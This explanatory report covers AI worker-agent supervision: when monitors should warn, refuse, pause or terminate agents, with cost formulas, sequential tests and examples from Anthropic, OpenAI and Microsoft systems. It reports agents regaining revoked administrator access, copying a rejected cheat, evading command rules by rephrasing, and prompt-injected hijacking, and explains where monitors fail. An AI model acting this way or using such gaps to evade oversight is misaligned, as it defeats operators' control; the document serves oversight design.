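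The numbers for one robot show why this rate is so low. About 14 percent of its attempts failed, and each failure used all 220 steps allowed, a loss the team valued at roughly 0.23 resets. The loss from a false alarm was about 1.24 resets. Stopping every failure at the first step would save about 0.031 resets per attempt, so false alarms on just 3 percent of successful attempts would cancel the gain. Across the two robot control systems in the main tests, an ideal detector of this kind would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3 percent.

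Real monitors miss some failures and notice others late, so they must interrupt even fewer successful attempts to be worth using. One monitor raised an alarm when the robot arm had stopped making progress. It caught 88 percent of one system's failures, but on average only at step 133, which lowered its break-even rate for interrupting successful attempts to 1.0 percent. It interrupted 7.25 percent of them. For the other system, the break-even rate was 0.45 percent and the actual rate was 7.04 percent. In both cases, the operator would have done better to ignore every alarm.

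Using the same alarms to trigger the scripted recovery cut the excess cost over never intervening by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. A wrongly interrupted robot lost a few seconds instead of the whole attempt. Even so, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening in the main tests. One was better in some tests where the team had weakened the robots to make them fail more often.

The exact percentages depend on assumptions. The team chose the penalty for a reset instead of measuring it, and every failure was a timeout, whereas real robots can break things. The conclusion about the progress monitor still held when the team weighted time five times as heavily relative to a reset.

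### Poor work and dangerous work

Vasudev and colleagues counted failed tasks, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues counted lost time, but neither team measured harm to anyone outside the task. At worst, a failing agent in these experiments failed one task or wasted one attempt, so *M* was never much larger than *F* and was often smaller. Both studies are strong evidence against stopping workers that seem to be doing a bad job, but much weaker evidence against stopping workers that may be about to do damage.

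If a worker is about to delete other people's training jobs, a stop succeeds as soon as the jobs are safe, whether or not the worker ever finishes its own task. The recovery rate doesn't matter in that case. Even the critic that did so badly with MiniMax-M2.1 could be worth having. If each task is worth $200, losing 26 successes per 100 tasks costs an average of $52 per task. The critic would repay this if it also prevented $25,000 of damage once in every 480 tasks or so. (The experiment gives no reason to think it would, since the critic had learned to predict failure, not danger.)

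A single risk score hides the difference between poor work and dangerous actions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may be equally likely to open the wrong file or email the wrong person. The agent can close the file, but it may have no way to take back the email. A rule for stops should therefore have separate thresholds for poor work and for dangerous actions. For poor work, the supervisor should leave the worker alone by default until a trial shows that interrupting it helps.

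### When the harm is unknown or catastrophic

*M* is usually the hardest quantity to estimate, but an operator seldom needs an exact figure. Solving the formula for *M* shows that a flag justifies a stop when the harm exceeds *F*(1 − *p*)/(*ap*). If a stop costs $200 and prevents half of the harm, and the flag is right 17 percent of the time, the threshold is about $1,950. The operator then only has to judge whether the flagged action, if it is misbehavior, would do more than about $2,000 of damage on average, which an engineer can do quickly for most commands.

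The average damage matters more than the typical damage. Suppose nine out of ten misbehaving workers would do $500 of damage and the tenth would do $50,000. The average is $5,450, which gives a threshold of about 7 percent, so the flag justifies a stop, although it would not if the threshold were based on the most likely damage of $500.

An operator can also limit how often harmful actions occur instead of estimating how much harm they do. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phones, blocks actions above a certain risk score and sets that score so that harmful actions make up no more than a chosen share of all steps. This avoids estimating *M*, but it treats every harmful action as equally bad. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a rule that lets the agent act only if the expected loss is small and the chance of a loss above a certain size is below a limit.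 The second condition is there because the expected loss might be small even when a rare disaster is possible.

The formula gives a strange answer when *M* is very large. If a worker could conceivably cause $10 billion of damage and a stop would prevent half of it, the threshold for a $200 stop is 4 in 100 million. Nobody can show that a worker is safer than that, so the operator would have to stop every worker, flagged or not. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for money and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the price.

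*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those engineers gave before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, and answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. That doesn't help much with a single worker agent tidying up a code repository, where the probability really is tiny, though it may be a good reply in a debate about whether to build more powerful AI.

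Some theories of choice allow people to disregard very small probabilities. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) argues that a gamble on a huge payoff is rationally required only if, for every level of total outcome, it offers at least as good a chance as the safe option of reaching that level, once we include our uncertainty about everything else that affects the total. Below some probability, a gamble can't meet this condition, however large the payoff. But the proposed cutoff is at most about one in a billion, which is lower than the 4 in 100 million in the example, so the operator could not disregard that probability on these grounds.

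*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* also gives a case against ignoring small risks, using a physics experiment with a very small chance of causing a global disaster. The expected number of deaths is that chance multiplied by the number of people who would die. If killing that many people for certain would be unacceptable, the paper argues, the risk is at least as unacceptable, because people normally prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss.

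An operator gets a more useful answer by matching each harm with its own probability. A flag that is 17 percent likely to be right about an unauthorized deletion doesn't mean a 17 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster. If the chance of disaster is about the same with or without the flag, the flag is no reason to stop the worker. Any good reason to stop it existed before the run began, when the operator could have lowered *M* by cutting off the worker's access to critical systems.

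Stopping a worker can also, in unlikely cases, cause a disaster, for example if the worker is repairing a security flaw or moving a hospital's database off a failing machine. If the operator counts unlikely disasters from letting the worker continue, it also has to count those from stopping it, and *F* is then no longer $200. The comparison then depends on which disaster is more likely, and judging that takes evidence about the worker and its task.

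Sometimes one adviser's estimate of *M* is thousands of times higher than everyone else's, and averaging the estimates would let that adviser decide the matter alone. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) analyzes the same problem among competing moral theories, and finds that dropping the most extreme values reduces it and taking the median removes it. An operator can use these methods when advisers disagree, but not on the range of outcomes they all accept as possible. In the earlier example, where the damage could be $500 or $50,000, the median is $500, which ignores the $50,000 case that justified the stop.

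A few actions would cause catastrophic harm but involve systems that workers need to do their jobs. An operator can restrict those actions for every worker without evidence against any of the workers. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) describes agents that normally act alone when they are at least 90 percent confident, but may not do so on high-voltage switches or emergency stop systems, however confident they are. Such a restriction costs little if the actions are rare. If workers propose them 100 times a year and each refusal costs $10, refusing them all costs $1,000 a year, while terminating 10,000 workers at $200 each would cost $2 million.

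## Acting at once or waiting for more evidence

An operator can use the break-even probability to judge whether a stop is worthwhile on the evidence available now. Better evidence is often available a minute later, because the worker has taken more actions or someone has looked into the flag. Waiting for it avoids some false stops but lets a worker that is misbehaving keep doing harm.

### What a minute of waiting costs

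Let *p* be the probability that the worker is misbehaving, *h* the harm a misbehaving worker does per minute, and *t* the delay in minutes. Waiting pays only while

expected saving from better evidence > *p* × *h* × *t*.

Suppose a flag is 17 percent likely to be right, a false stop costs $200, and the harm at stake is large enough to justify a stop. Stopping at once wastes an average of $166 (83 percent of $200). A check that settled the question for certain would save all of that, so the longest worthwhile wait depends on how fast the harm builds up:

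| Harm per minute | Average cost of each minute's wait | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1.70 | 98 minutes |
| $100 | $17 | 10 minutes |
| $1,000 | $170 | just under a minute |

A check that clears only half of the false alarms halves these times. Evidence that couldn't change the decision isn't worth waiting for. If the flag is too weak to justify a stop, the supervisor would let the worker continue anyway, so watching for more evidence does no extra harm.

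The rule assumes that harm builds up steadily. For harm that happens all at once, such as copying a private file, the operator should replace *h* × *t* with the value of the file times the chance that a misbehaving worker copies it during the wait.

### Adding up the evidence

Statisticians have a standard method for deciding when to stop collecting evidence, the sequential test, which Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out. Its first use was in factories, where inspectors wanted to accept or reject a batch after checking as few items as possible. Applied to a worker agent, it has three steps:

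1. For each action, divide the probability of that result (flagged or not flagged) if the worker is misbehaving by its probability if the worker is harmless. The natural logarithm of this ratio is the score.
2. Add the score to a running total that starts at zero.
3. Stop the worker if the total reaches an upper boundary, clear it if the total falls to a lower boundary, and otherwise keep watching.

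The boundaries depend on the error rates the operator will accept. If α is the share of harmless workers the operator will tolerate stopping and β is the share of misbehaving workers it will tolerate missing, the upper boundary is approximately ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower boundary is approximately ln(β/(1 − α)). With α at 0.1 percent and β at 10 percent, the boundaries are about 6.8 and −2.3.

Now suppose that one in ten of a misbehaving worker's actions is dangerous, and that the detector has the error rates Anthropic measured for auto mode, 0.4 percent for false positives and 17 percent for misses. The detector then flags 8.66 percent of a misbehaving worker's actions (0.1 × 83 percent plus 0.9 × 0.4 percent) and 0.4 percent of a harmless worker's. The scores are:

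| Result | Misbehaving worker | Harmless worker | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8.66% | 0.4% | 21.7 | +3.1 |
| Not flagged | 91.34% | 99.6% | 0.917 | −0.09 |

Two flags bring the total to about 6.2 at most, which is below the boundary. Three bring it to 9.2, which crosses the boundary if no more than 27 unflagged actions came before the third flag.

Wald's original test ends once it has cleared the worker, which here takes 27 unflagged actions in a row. That makes sense for a batch of goods, but a worker can go wrong later, for example after reading a hostile web page. If the lower boundary were removed and the total kept falling, it would reach −26 after 300 clean actions, and the worker would have to collect 11 flags before the supervisor stopped it. A variant called CUSUM (cumulative sum) never lets the total fall below zero, so the supervisor can still stop a worker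 quickly if it goes wrong after a long clean record.

With CUSUM, every new stretch of work brings another chance of a false stop. In this example, it would stop a little under 1 percent of harmless runs of 300 actions, instead of 0.1 percent. Stopping at the first flag would be far worse, ending about 70 percent of them. At Gusto, the Anthropic customer mentioned earlier, terminating runs at the first refusal would have ended about 10 percent of sessions.

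A misbehaving worker would take roughly 40 actions on average before CUSUM stopped it, and about four of them would be dangerous. Adding up evidence can still be faster than reacting to single observations. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compares detectors that watch a model's text for the start of a made-up statement, each set to raise the same number of false alarms. Adding up the scores caught the start about 4.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) sooner than applying a threshold to each score alone. The single-score threshold has to be high to avoid false alarms, so it can miss a series of moderately suspicious scores. Switching to a better scoring model sped up detection by about 13 tokens.

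An operator can also choose the upper boundary from the break-even probability. Suppose one worker in 1,000 misbehaves. In the earlier example with $50,000 at risk and a $200 stop, the break-even probability was 0.8 percent, and a single flag is enough to raise the probability of misbehavior above it. With $500 at risk, the break-even probability was 44 percent, and exceeding it takes three flags from the same detector.

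Simple counts can work in much the same way. Claude Code's limit of three blocks in a row corresponds to a total of 9.2 in this example. Its other limit is twenty blocks in a session, and clean actions don't reduce that count, so a harmless worker that is wrongly blocked on 0.4 percent of its actions would reach the limit after about 5,000 actions. It is reasonable to ask the user at that point whether to continue, but the count is weak grounds for termination.

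A monitor should discount old evidence according to how many actions the worker has taken since, rather than how much time has passed. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, replayed 20 recorded debugging runs through a monitor whose evidence lost half its strength every 150 seconds. The alarm went off and stayed on in every run when actions were one second apart, but went off in only one run when the same actions were a minute apart. A CUSUM that counted errors per action gave identical results at every speed. A clock-based monitor tested on a fast worker may therefore fail when used on one that waits for human approvals.

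### When more flags add little

This calculation assumes that each flag is independent evidence. If a harmless worker deletes a temporary folder it created and the classifier mistakes the folder for someone else's data, the classifier will probably make the same mistake when the worker tries again. After three attempts the total is 9.2, but the supervisor has learned nothing new since the first. If all wrongly flagged workers retried twice and were flagged each time, three flags would be as common as one, and the supervisor would again stop about 70 percent of harmless 300-action runs.

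Recorded runs show how much evidence a repeated flag adds. If, for example, a second flag soon follows the first in 50 percent of harmless runs and 60 percent of misbehaving ones, it should add ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.2, instead of 3.1. A cruder fix is to count all flags on the same command and target as one. *E-valuator* (2025) describes a more general approach that compares whole sequences of scores from runs that ended well with those from runs that ended badly, so it doesn't have to assume that each score is independent of the last.

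Sequential tests also can't help if one action is enough to do the damage. A supervisor that needs three flags will let a worker delete a database on the first. For actions like this, the supervisor has to decide before the command runs, using a single flag and the break-even probability. The running total is still useful for deciding whether a worker that keeps proposing such actions should continue.

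### Learn then Bet

A supervisor has to count signs of trouble, but the obvious ones also appear in runs that succeed. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had software learn the signs from past runs. They gave 300 real programming problems to a coding agent based on Ministral 3 8B, a small model, and used 180 of the runs for learning and 120 for testing. They defined a run as needing intervention if it would end in failure.

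The team used a language model to come up with signs of trouble, such as three failed tool calls in a row, and expanded these into 5,356 yes-or-no conditions. A search program then looked for a combination that was true for most steps of failing runs but few steps of successful ones. The best combination had seven rules built from ten conditions. One rule fires when the worker has made at least eight repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps.

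The rules were far from a perfect guide. From step 50 on, the share of steps at which a rule had fired stayed at or below 68 percent in 31 of the 34 successful training runs, but stayed at or above 88 percent in only 59 of the 146 failing ones. The team treated any run above the midpoint, 78 percent, as needing intervention.

The supervisor then bets against the hypothesis that no intervention is needed. It starts with an imaginary $1, which grows by 6.5 percent at each step where a rule fires and shrinks by 23 percent at every other step. The supervisor stops the run if the money reaches $100. If rules fire 78 percent of the time, the gains and losses cancel out on average, and the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1 percent. This is a form of Wald's test that multiplies instead of adding.

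Chen and colleagues prove limits on both false stops and misses for the next run, and a proof-checking program has verified the mathematics. The limits hold with high probability under two main conditions. First, new successful runs must resemble the successful runs used for learning, and new failing runs must resemble the failing ones. The limits can therefore fail for a new model or a different kind of task. Second, the learning procedure must be stable, so that leaving out one training run rarely changes the result much. The steps within a run don't have to be independent. The 1 percent covers only the betting, and the full limit on false stops adds an allowance for errors in learning the rules, which can't be small with 34 successful runs to learn from.

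In the test, the supervisor stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones. The false-stop rate was therefore 13.6 percent, though with so few successful runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 35 percent. Stopping early saved 34 percent of the tokens but lost three solved problems. That may be worthwhile if the operator can use the saved tokens for other tasks.

About 91 percent of the stops were correct, but this is less impressive than it sounds because 82 percent of the runs were going to fail anyway. If the agent had failed only 20 percent of the time, about 35 percent of the stops would have been correct at the same error rates.

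In two of the stopped runs, waiting longer could not have helped the supervisor tell the workers apart unless its rules had begun to give different results. One worker kept repeating an edit that could not succeed because the text it was trying to replace wasn't in the file. The other had already made the change that would solve its problem, and was running tests and searching the documentation. At least one rule fired at each of the first 73 steps in both runs, so the evidence against the two workers was identical and the supervisor stopped both at step 73. Some of the rules count errors from early in the run, so a few early mistakes can keep triggering them long afterwards.

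This supervisor also cannot stop anything before step 73, even if a rule fires every time. That delay is acceptable when a failing run only wastes tokens, but it would be far too long for a worker that might leak data.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set a time limit on waiting. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure:

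1. Activation classifiers, which are detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, check every token the model produces.
2. The classifiers pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators that use increasing amounts of computing. These examine the worker's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior or attempts to defeat safeguards.
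3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system picks up the activity.
4. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. The teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the flag is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, which OpenAI considered a greater cybersecurity risk, the monitoring covers all uses involving tools. The investigators reduce the need to wait because they get better evidence by using more compute to examine a suspicious action, instead of letting the worker act again.

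The last step puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the activity to continue. Suppose 17 of 100 alerts are real, and within half an hour staff can confirm 10 of them and show that 70 of the other 83 are false. That leaves 20 undecided cases, 7 real and 13 false. If staff had to prove misbehavior before pausing anything, all 20 would continue. Under OpenAI's rule all 20 are paused, so the company accepts 13 unnecessary pauses to catch 7 more real cases. That is worthwhile if a missed case does more than about twice as much harm as an unnecessary pause, which seems very likely when the alert concerns a critical security boundary. The rule also keeps staff from using an unresolved investigation as a reason to do nothing.

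OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the models it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. Monitoring a run that uses $1,000 of computing therefore costs about $200, whether or not it finds anything. If one run in 1,000 misbehaves, the monitoring has to prevent an average of $200,000 of harm per misbehaving run to pay for itself. A model that can break into other companies' systems could easily do that much damage, but a model that only edits documents probably couldn't. This supports OpenAI's decision to require the monitoring only for capable models with tools.

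Over the two half-hours, a worker can keep acting for up to an hour before the pause, or longer if the classifiers don't detect the activity immediately. In Modgil's measurements of a coding agent, the median time between actions was 1.53 seconds. At that speed, a worker takes about 2,350 actions in an hour. If one in ten is dangerous, as in the example above, about 235 of them are dangerous. The sequential test would usually stop the worker in about a minute. Modgil used a small, fast model on small projects, and more capable models are often slower. But even at 30 seconds per action, the worker would complete 12 dangerous actions in the hour.

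Acting within an hour can still limit a long intrusion. On July 19, a 30-minute limit would have led OpenAI to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs about five hours sooner. The same limit would do little against a worker that can delete a database or publish a password with a single command.

OpenAI says that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves," and it eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that already monitor customers' use of Astra and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorized before anyone reviews it. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then be able to review the action and let the task continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API simply stops.

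Pausing a worker during the review prevents further harm if it is misbehaving, but wastes time if it is harmless. If that time is worth $1 a minute and the flag has a 17 percent chance of being right, pausing costs less on average than letting the worker run when a misbehaving worker would do more than about $5 of harm a minute. OpenAI warns that the system will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

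## Choosing the mildest stop that removes the danger

A false alarm does little harm if the worker can carry on a moment later, but it can destroy days of work if it ends the run. Rules for a supervisor therefore have to specify what it may do about a flag, as well as how strong the evidence must be. The possible responses, roughly from mild to severe, are:

| Response | What it prevents | Cost if the worker was harmless | Reversible? | How it can fail |
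|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Mistakes the worker is willing to correct | A brief distraction | Yes | The worker ignores or forgets it |
| Refusing one action | That action | Usually one retry | Yes, by approving the action | The worker gets the same result another way |
| Withdrawing a permission or credential | Every action that needs it | Delay until someone restores it | Yes | The worker finds other access |
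| Pausing | All further actions | Lost time | Yes, unless circumstances have changed | Actions already under way continue |
| Isolating from other agents | The spread of misbehavior and stolen access | Delay for agents that need its work | Mostly | The worker does harm alone or finds a new channel |
| Terminating | All further actions by that run | All unsaved work | No | Sub-agents, credentials and half-finished changes remain |
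| Undoing completed work | Lasting damage from reversible actions | Good work, including other people's | Only with a saved copy | Nobody can recall sent messages or copied data |

Claude Code uses warnings where a harsher response would waste work. A detector scans web pages, files and command output for planted instructions. If it finds any, Anthropic explains, it adds a warning telling the worker to distrust the content and return to the user's request. Claude Code also adds a warning when a sub-agent (a worker started by another worker) returns results after a suspicious run, but it keeps the results in case the alarm is false.

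However, instructions lose their effect over a long run. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents written guidance on how to avoid repeating an earlier failure and tracked 173 new attempts. By the fifth tool call, 29 percent of the agents had broken at least one instruction, and by the thirteenth about half had. A warning just before a dangerous action may work better than guidance at the start, but it still leaves the decision to the worker, so it is poor protection if a hostile web page has hijacked that worker.

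Withdrawing a permission works best when it removes the access itself, because a worker can often get around a restriction on a command by rephrasing it. For example, users can make Claude Code ask for approval before any command that begins with "git push", which uploads code. Anthropic warns that the rule doesn't match if the worker adds an extra option after "git". Revoking the credential for uploads would block both versions. Even that fails if the worker can find another way to get access, as OpenAI's agents did within three days of losing their credentials in July.

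A pause keeps the worker's state but not the state of everything around it. A worker paused in the middle of an upgrade may leave a service down. Others may also change its files during the pause, so it should check them again before continuing.

Isolation is useful when the main danger is a worker's influence on others, but it doesn't remove what the worker has already shared. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied a cheat from a shared file even after a reviewer had rejected it, so the operator may also need to remove the worker's contributions.

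Undoing work can itself be destructive. Restoring yesterday's copy of a database removes the worker's changes, along with everything customers have entered since. An operator should first save a copy of the current state, so that someone can reverse the undo if it turns out to be a mistake.

### Refusing an action and letting the worker continue

When auto mode refuses an action, the worker receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without trying to get around the refusal. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee wanted read-only access to billing data, but Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account, and auto mode detected the mismatch. A narrower role would have been enough, so there was no reason to end the run.

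As described earlier, after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code falls back on asking the user, or ends the run if there is nobody to ask.

Ending every run at the first refusal would be unusable. The earlier calculation gave a 70 percent chance of a false flag in 300 harmless actions, and for a session of 500 the chance is

1 − 0.996^500 ≈ 86.5 percent.

The average such session has two false refusals, which means only two retries if the worker may continue. Gusto's figure is much lower, with a refusal in about 10 percent of sessions, but the same calculation gives that percentage for sessions of about 26 checked actions. Gusto's figure may be lower because most real sessions are short, or because the refusals cluster in a few of them.

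Clustered false refusals make a harmless session much more likely to reach the limit of three in a row. If errors were independent, only about one harmless 500-action session in 31,000 would reach it. If half of all false refusals led directly to another, because the worker tried something similar, about 39 percent would. That rate is tolerable when reaching the limit means asking the user a question. For an unattended run, saving the worker's state and waiting for the user would be better than terminating.

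Workers often recover from a refusal without help. Codex does so more than half the time. In the illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the worker found a safer alternative after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The worker has to know which alternatives are acceptable. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex tells the worker not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. The worker may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask. Codex also tells the worker when the reviewer has only timed out, since a timeout doesn't show that the action is dangerous.

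Codex interrupts the worker after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, within one turn (the work it does in response to one user message). The window of 50 reviews suits long runs better than Claude Code's limit of twenty refusals per session, because old refusals stop counting as new reviews come in.

Both tools let a person correct a mistaken refusal. A Codex user can approve the exact action for one retry, which the reviewer still checks and can refuse again. In auto mode, a user can lift many refusals by asking specifically for the action, such as overwriting a particular code branch. Asking doesn't lift refusals under the strictest rules, which by default cover sending private data outside. To take an action those rules block, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

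Repeated refusals can also mean that the supervisor lacks information. Anthropic says that when auto mode keeps blocking the same destination, it usually has no record that the organization trusts that destination. Whoever responds to three refusals in a row should therefore check the supervisor's settings as well as the worker's behavior.

### When the review comes after the action

Auto mode checks each action before it runs, so it can let the worker continue. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a different system for software that developers build on the company's API (the interface through which programs use its models). The monitor reviews the worker's reasoning and actions while the worker continues. If it finds a possible problem, it can stop the whole conversation, and the API has no general way to resume it.

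A harmful action may already be complete when the supervisor stops the conversation, and stopping doesn't undo it. A false alarm ends the conversation instead of causing one retry. OpenAI warns that a flag means only that the worker's actions need review, not that the worker disobeyed the user. Developers with long tasks should therefore save progress outside the conversation so that another worker can continue from it. They should also keep a check before any action that can't be undone, and OpenAI recommends human approval for consequential actions.

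The system automatically stops a worker's conversation only if the developer uses one of three features that let OpenAI recognize later requests as part of the same conversation. Without one of these features, OpenAI still monitors requests to its main interface and can send alerts, but the worker continues. The monitoring doesn't cover another interface, Chat Completions.

### A separate threshold for each response

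Since each response has its own cost and prevents its own share of the harm, each needs its own threshold. An operator should compare a severe response with the next milder one, rather than with doing nothing. If *F*₁ and *a*₁ are the cost of a false stop and the share of harm prevented for the milder response, and *F*₂ and *a*₂ are the same quantities for the more severe one, the extra severity is worthwhile when

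*p* > (*F*₂ − *F*₁) / [(*F*₂ − *F*₁) + (*a*₂ − *a*₁)*M*].

This is the break-even formula with the extra cost and extra protection instead of the totals. In the invented example below, a misbehaving worker would do $5,000 of harm. The last column shows the average gain from responding to a flag that is 17 percent likely to be right.

| Response | Cost of a false stop | Harm prevented | Threshold against doing nothing | Threshold against the row above | Average gain |
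|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the action | $2 | 60% | 0.07% | n/a | $508 |
| Pause | $40 | 90% | 0.9% | 2.5% | $732 |
| Terminate | $400 | 95% | 7.8% | 59% | $476 |

Pausing the worker is better than terminating it, because termination prevents only slightly more harm and is ten times as disruptive when the flag is wrong. An operator who compared termination only with doing nothing would terminate the worker, since 17 percent is well above 7.8 percent. For the robot arms discussed earlier, a brief recovery was also much less disruptive than a full reset on the same alarms.

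Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, measured how one alarm performs at different thresholds. They turned recorded runs into an automaton, a map of the kinds of step an agent takes and which steps follow which. A monitor followed each new run on the map and raised an alarm if the agent went around in loops too much. In 400 test runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, 337 failed and 63 succeeded. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

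| Loop threshold | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 287 (85.2%) | 45 (71%) | 86.4% |
| 0.842 | 220 (65.3%) | 23 (37%) | 90.5% |
| 0.917 | 131 (38.9%) | 6 (10%) | 95.6% |
| 0.957 | 38 (11.3%) | 0 | 100% |

The researchers suggest the strictest setting for automatic resets, where a false alarm does more harm, and the loosest for alerting a person. Matching the threshold to the response makes sense, but the loosest setting is too loose for alerts. It would alert someone in 332 of the 400 runs. Its flags are right 86.4 percent of the time, which is barely better than flagging every run, since 84.3 percent of runs fail. A flag this weak could justify an automatic backup, which has almost no downside, but it hardly justifies interrupting a person.

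The strictest setting raised no false alarms, but the test included only 63 successful runs, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 5 percent. If only 200 of 1,000 runs were going to fail, the monitor would catch about 23 of them and might reset as many as 37 successful ones. Operators who want automatic resets should first test the threshold on many more successful runs.

### Too many mild interventions

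Even mild interventions do harm if there are too many of them. Zhao and colleagues' AgentTether system can guide an agent before a run and correct it during the run. It watches for repeated identical tool calls, departures from the task, unexpected destructive operations, and missing steps that the guidance called for. It scores how far each action departs from the task and reacts at a lower score when more is at stake, with a threshold of 0.35 for destructive actions and 0.55 for those that only gather information.

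Several rules keep AgentTether from intervening too often:

- It needs a specific sign of trouble, and leaves a gap between interventions.
- It gives reminders about missing steps no more than three times in a run, and none before the agent has taken five steps.
- It chooses the least disruptive correction, usually a note added to a tool's result.
- It stops intervening once the agent has taken all the corrective steps the guidance called for.

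The team tested AgentTether on 83 simulated banking tasks that an agent had failed at first. Guidance alone led to success on 39, and adding live corrections raised this to 49. With the corrections, the agent completed 13 tasks that it had failed with guidance alone, but failed 3 that guidance alone had fixed. The gain on banking tasks was statistically significant, but there was no clear gain on retail or airline tasks.

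AgentTether intervened an average of 11.3 times per task in the 13 rescued tasks and 29.3 times in the 3 spoiled ones. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and a struggling agent naturally triggers more corrections. But in the logs, when warnings kept appearing around a step the task required, the agent went back to planning instead of taking the step, which suggests how corrections could do harm. The rules evidently did not keep the total low enough, so an operator should also cap the number of interventions of all kinds in a run.

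### Learning which response works

Operators often have to respond before they know the cause of a problem. In a cloud data center, finding the cause can take hours or days, according to Zhang and colleagues, whose study of Microsoft's servers compared rebooting with moving virtual machines elsewhere. Microsoft had already built a system, Narya, to learn by experiment which response suits each warning sign. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes its first 15 months in use.

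Narya predicts which servers are about to fail. It can then do nothing, keep new virtual machines off the server, move the running ones elsewhere with minimal disruption, restart the server's operating system while preserving the virtual machines' state, or send the server for diagnosis. About one in five predictions is wrong, so the response also has to suit servers that aren't about to fail.

Narya randomly assigned servers with the same warning sign to different responses, then counted interruptions to customers' virtual machines. It included interruptions on the servers that received moved machines, so that shifting interruptions to another server didn't count as preventing them. In March 2020, nine such experiments reduced interruptions by 26 percent compared with Microsoft's old fixed rules. Choosing the best response every time would have reduced them by 35 percent.

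For one storage error, the old rule blocked new virtual machines from a server for a week, tried to move the existing ones, and then sent the server for diagnosis. Narya tested returning the server to normal use at the end of the week instead. After Microsoft adopted this milder response, interruptions linked to that error fell by half.

After a few successful offline tests, the engineers expected another mild response, restarting the operating system, to help servers with a disk controller error. Narya tried it on 51 servers and it worked on none, because they didn't meet the conditions for such a restart. A mild response must still remove the problem, and the engineers couldn't tell whether this one would without trying it.

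The best response can also change. For one warning about slow storage, doing nothing seemed slightly better at first, but within about three months, blocking new virtual machines and moving the existing ones was consistently better. Microsoft then switched to a bandit algorithm, which favors the response with the best record but keeps trying the others in a small share of cases. *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, by Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues, reports that a successor to Narya, in use since 2024, has reduced reboots by a further 36 percent or more. The successor uses a version of the algorithm that also considers each server's circumstances.

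An operator could run similar experiments on AI workers when little is at stake. For example, if a worker keeps repeating a failing command, the supervisor could randomly either warn it or refuse the next attempt, and the operator could compare how many tasks succeed. This would be reckless for flags that might mean data theft, since some workers stealing data would get only a warning. The operator might also switch to a new model before the results are in, since the median Narya experiment needed about a month to find a clear winner and the longest needed 140 days.

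### What termination leaves behind

Ending a worker's process prevents its next action but not all the effects of its earlier ones. If a worker is stopped halfway through converting a database, both the old and new software may be unable to use it. When OpenAI stops a developer's conversation, it advises the developer to have the person responsible for the task compare the worker's actions with the intended work and review any changes already made.

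Sub-agents may also keep running after the parent agent that started them stops. In Claude Code, the parent's instructions to a sub-agent appear in place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorized. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the parent hands it over. A supervisor that terminates a parent for misbehaving needs a list of the sub-agents the parent started, because their own records may show nothing wrong.

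Credentials can also outlast the worker. On July 19, some of OpenAI's agents regained administrator access using material left behind by earlier agents whose runs had ended. The operator has to revoke every credential the worker held or could have copied, including any it shared with other agents.

Termination can also destroy evidence in memory and temporary files. Without that evidence, staff may be unable to find out what the worker did or whether the stop was correct, and the operator can't measure the supervisor's precision. OpenAI advises developers to keep their own records of requests, responses and tool calls, because its alerts don't include a complete history and sometimes omit the reason. An alert can also mark a request as paused when the system has only registered a block, so the developer still has to check that the worker has stopped.

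Most of these problems are avoidable if the operator does things in the right order:

1. Cut off the worker and its sub-agents from their tools and networks, and revoke their credentials.
2. Save the logs, changed files and, if possible, the worker's state.
3. End the processes and check that they have ended.
4. Review the changes, and repair or undo them where necessary.

The first step is close to a pause. It prevents most further harm, and staff can still resume the worker if the alarm was false. Even if a worker is certainly misbehaving, immediate termination isn't necessary when a pause would prevent as much harm.

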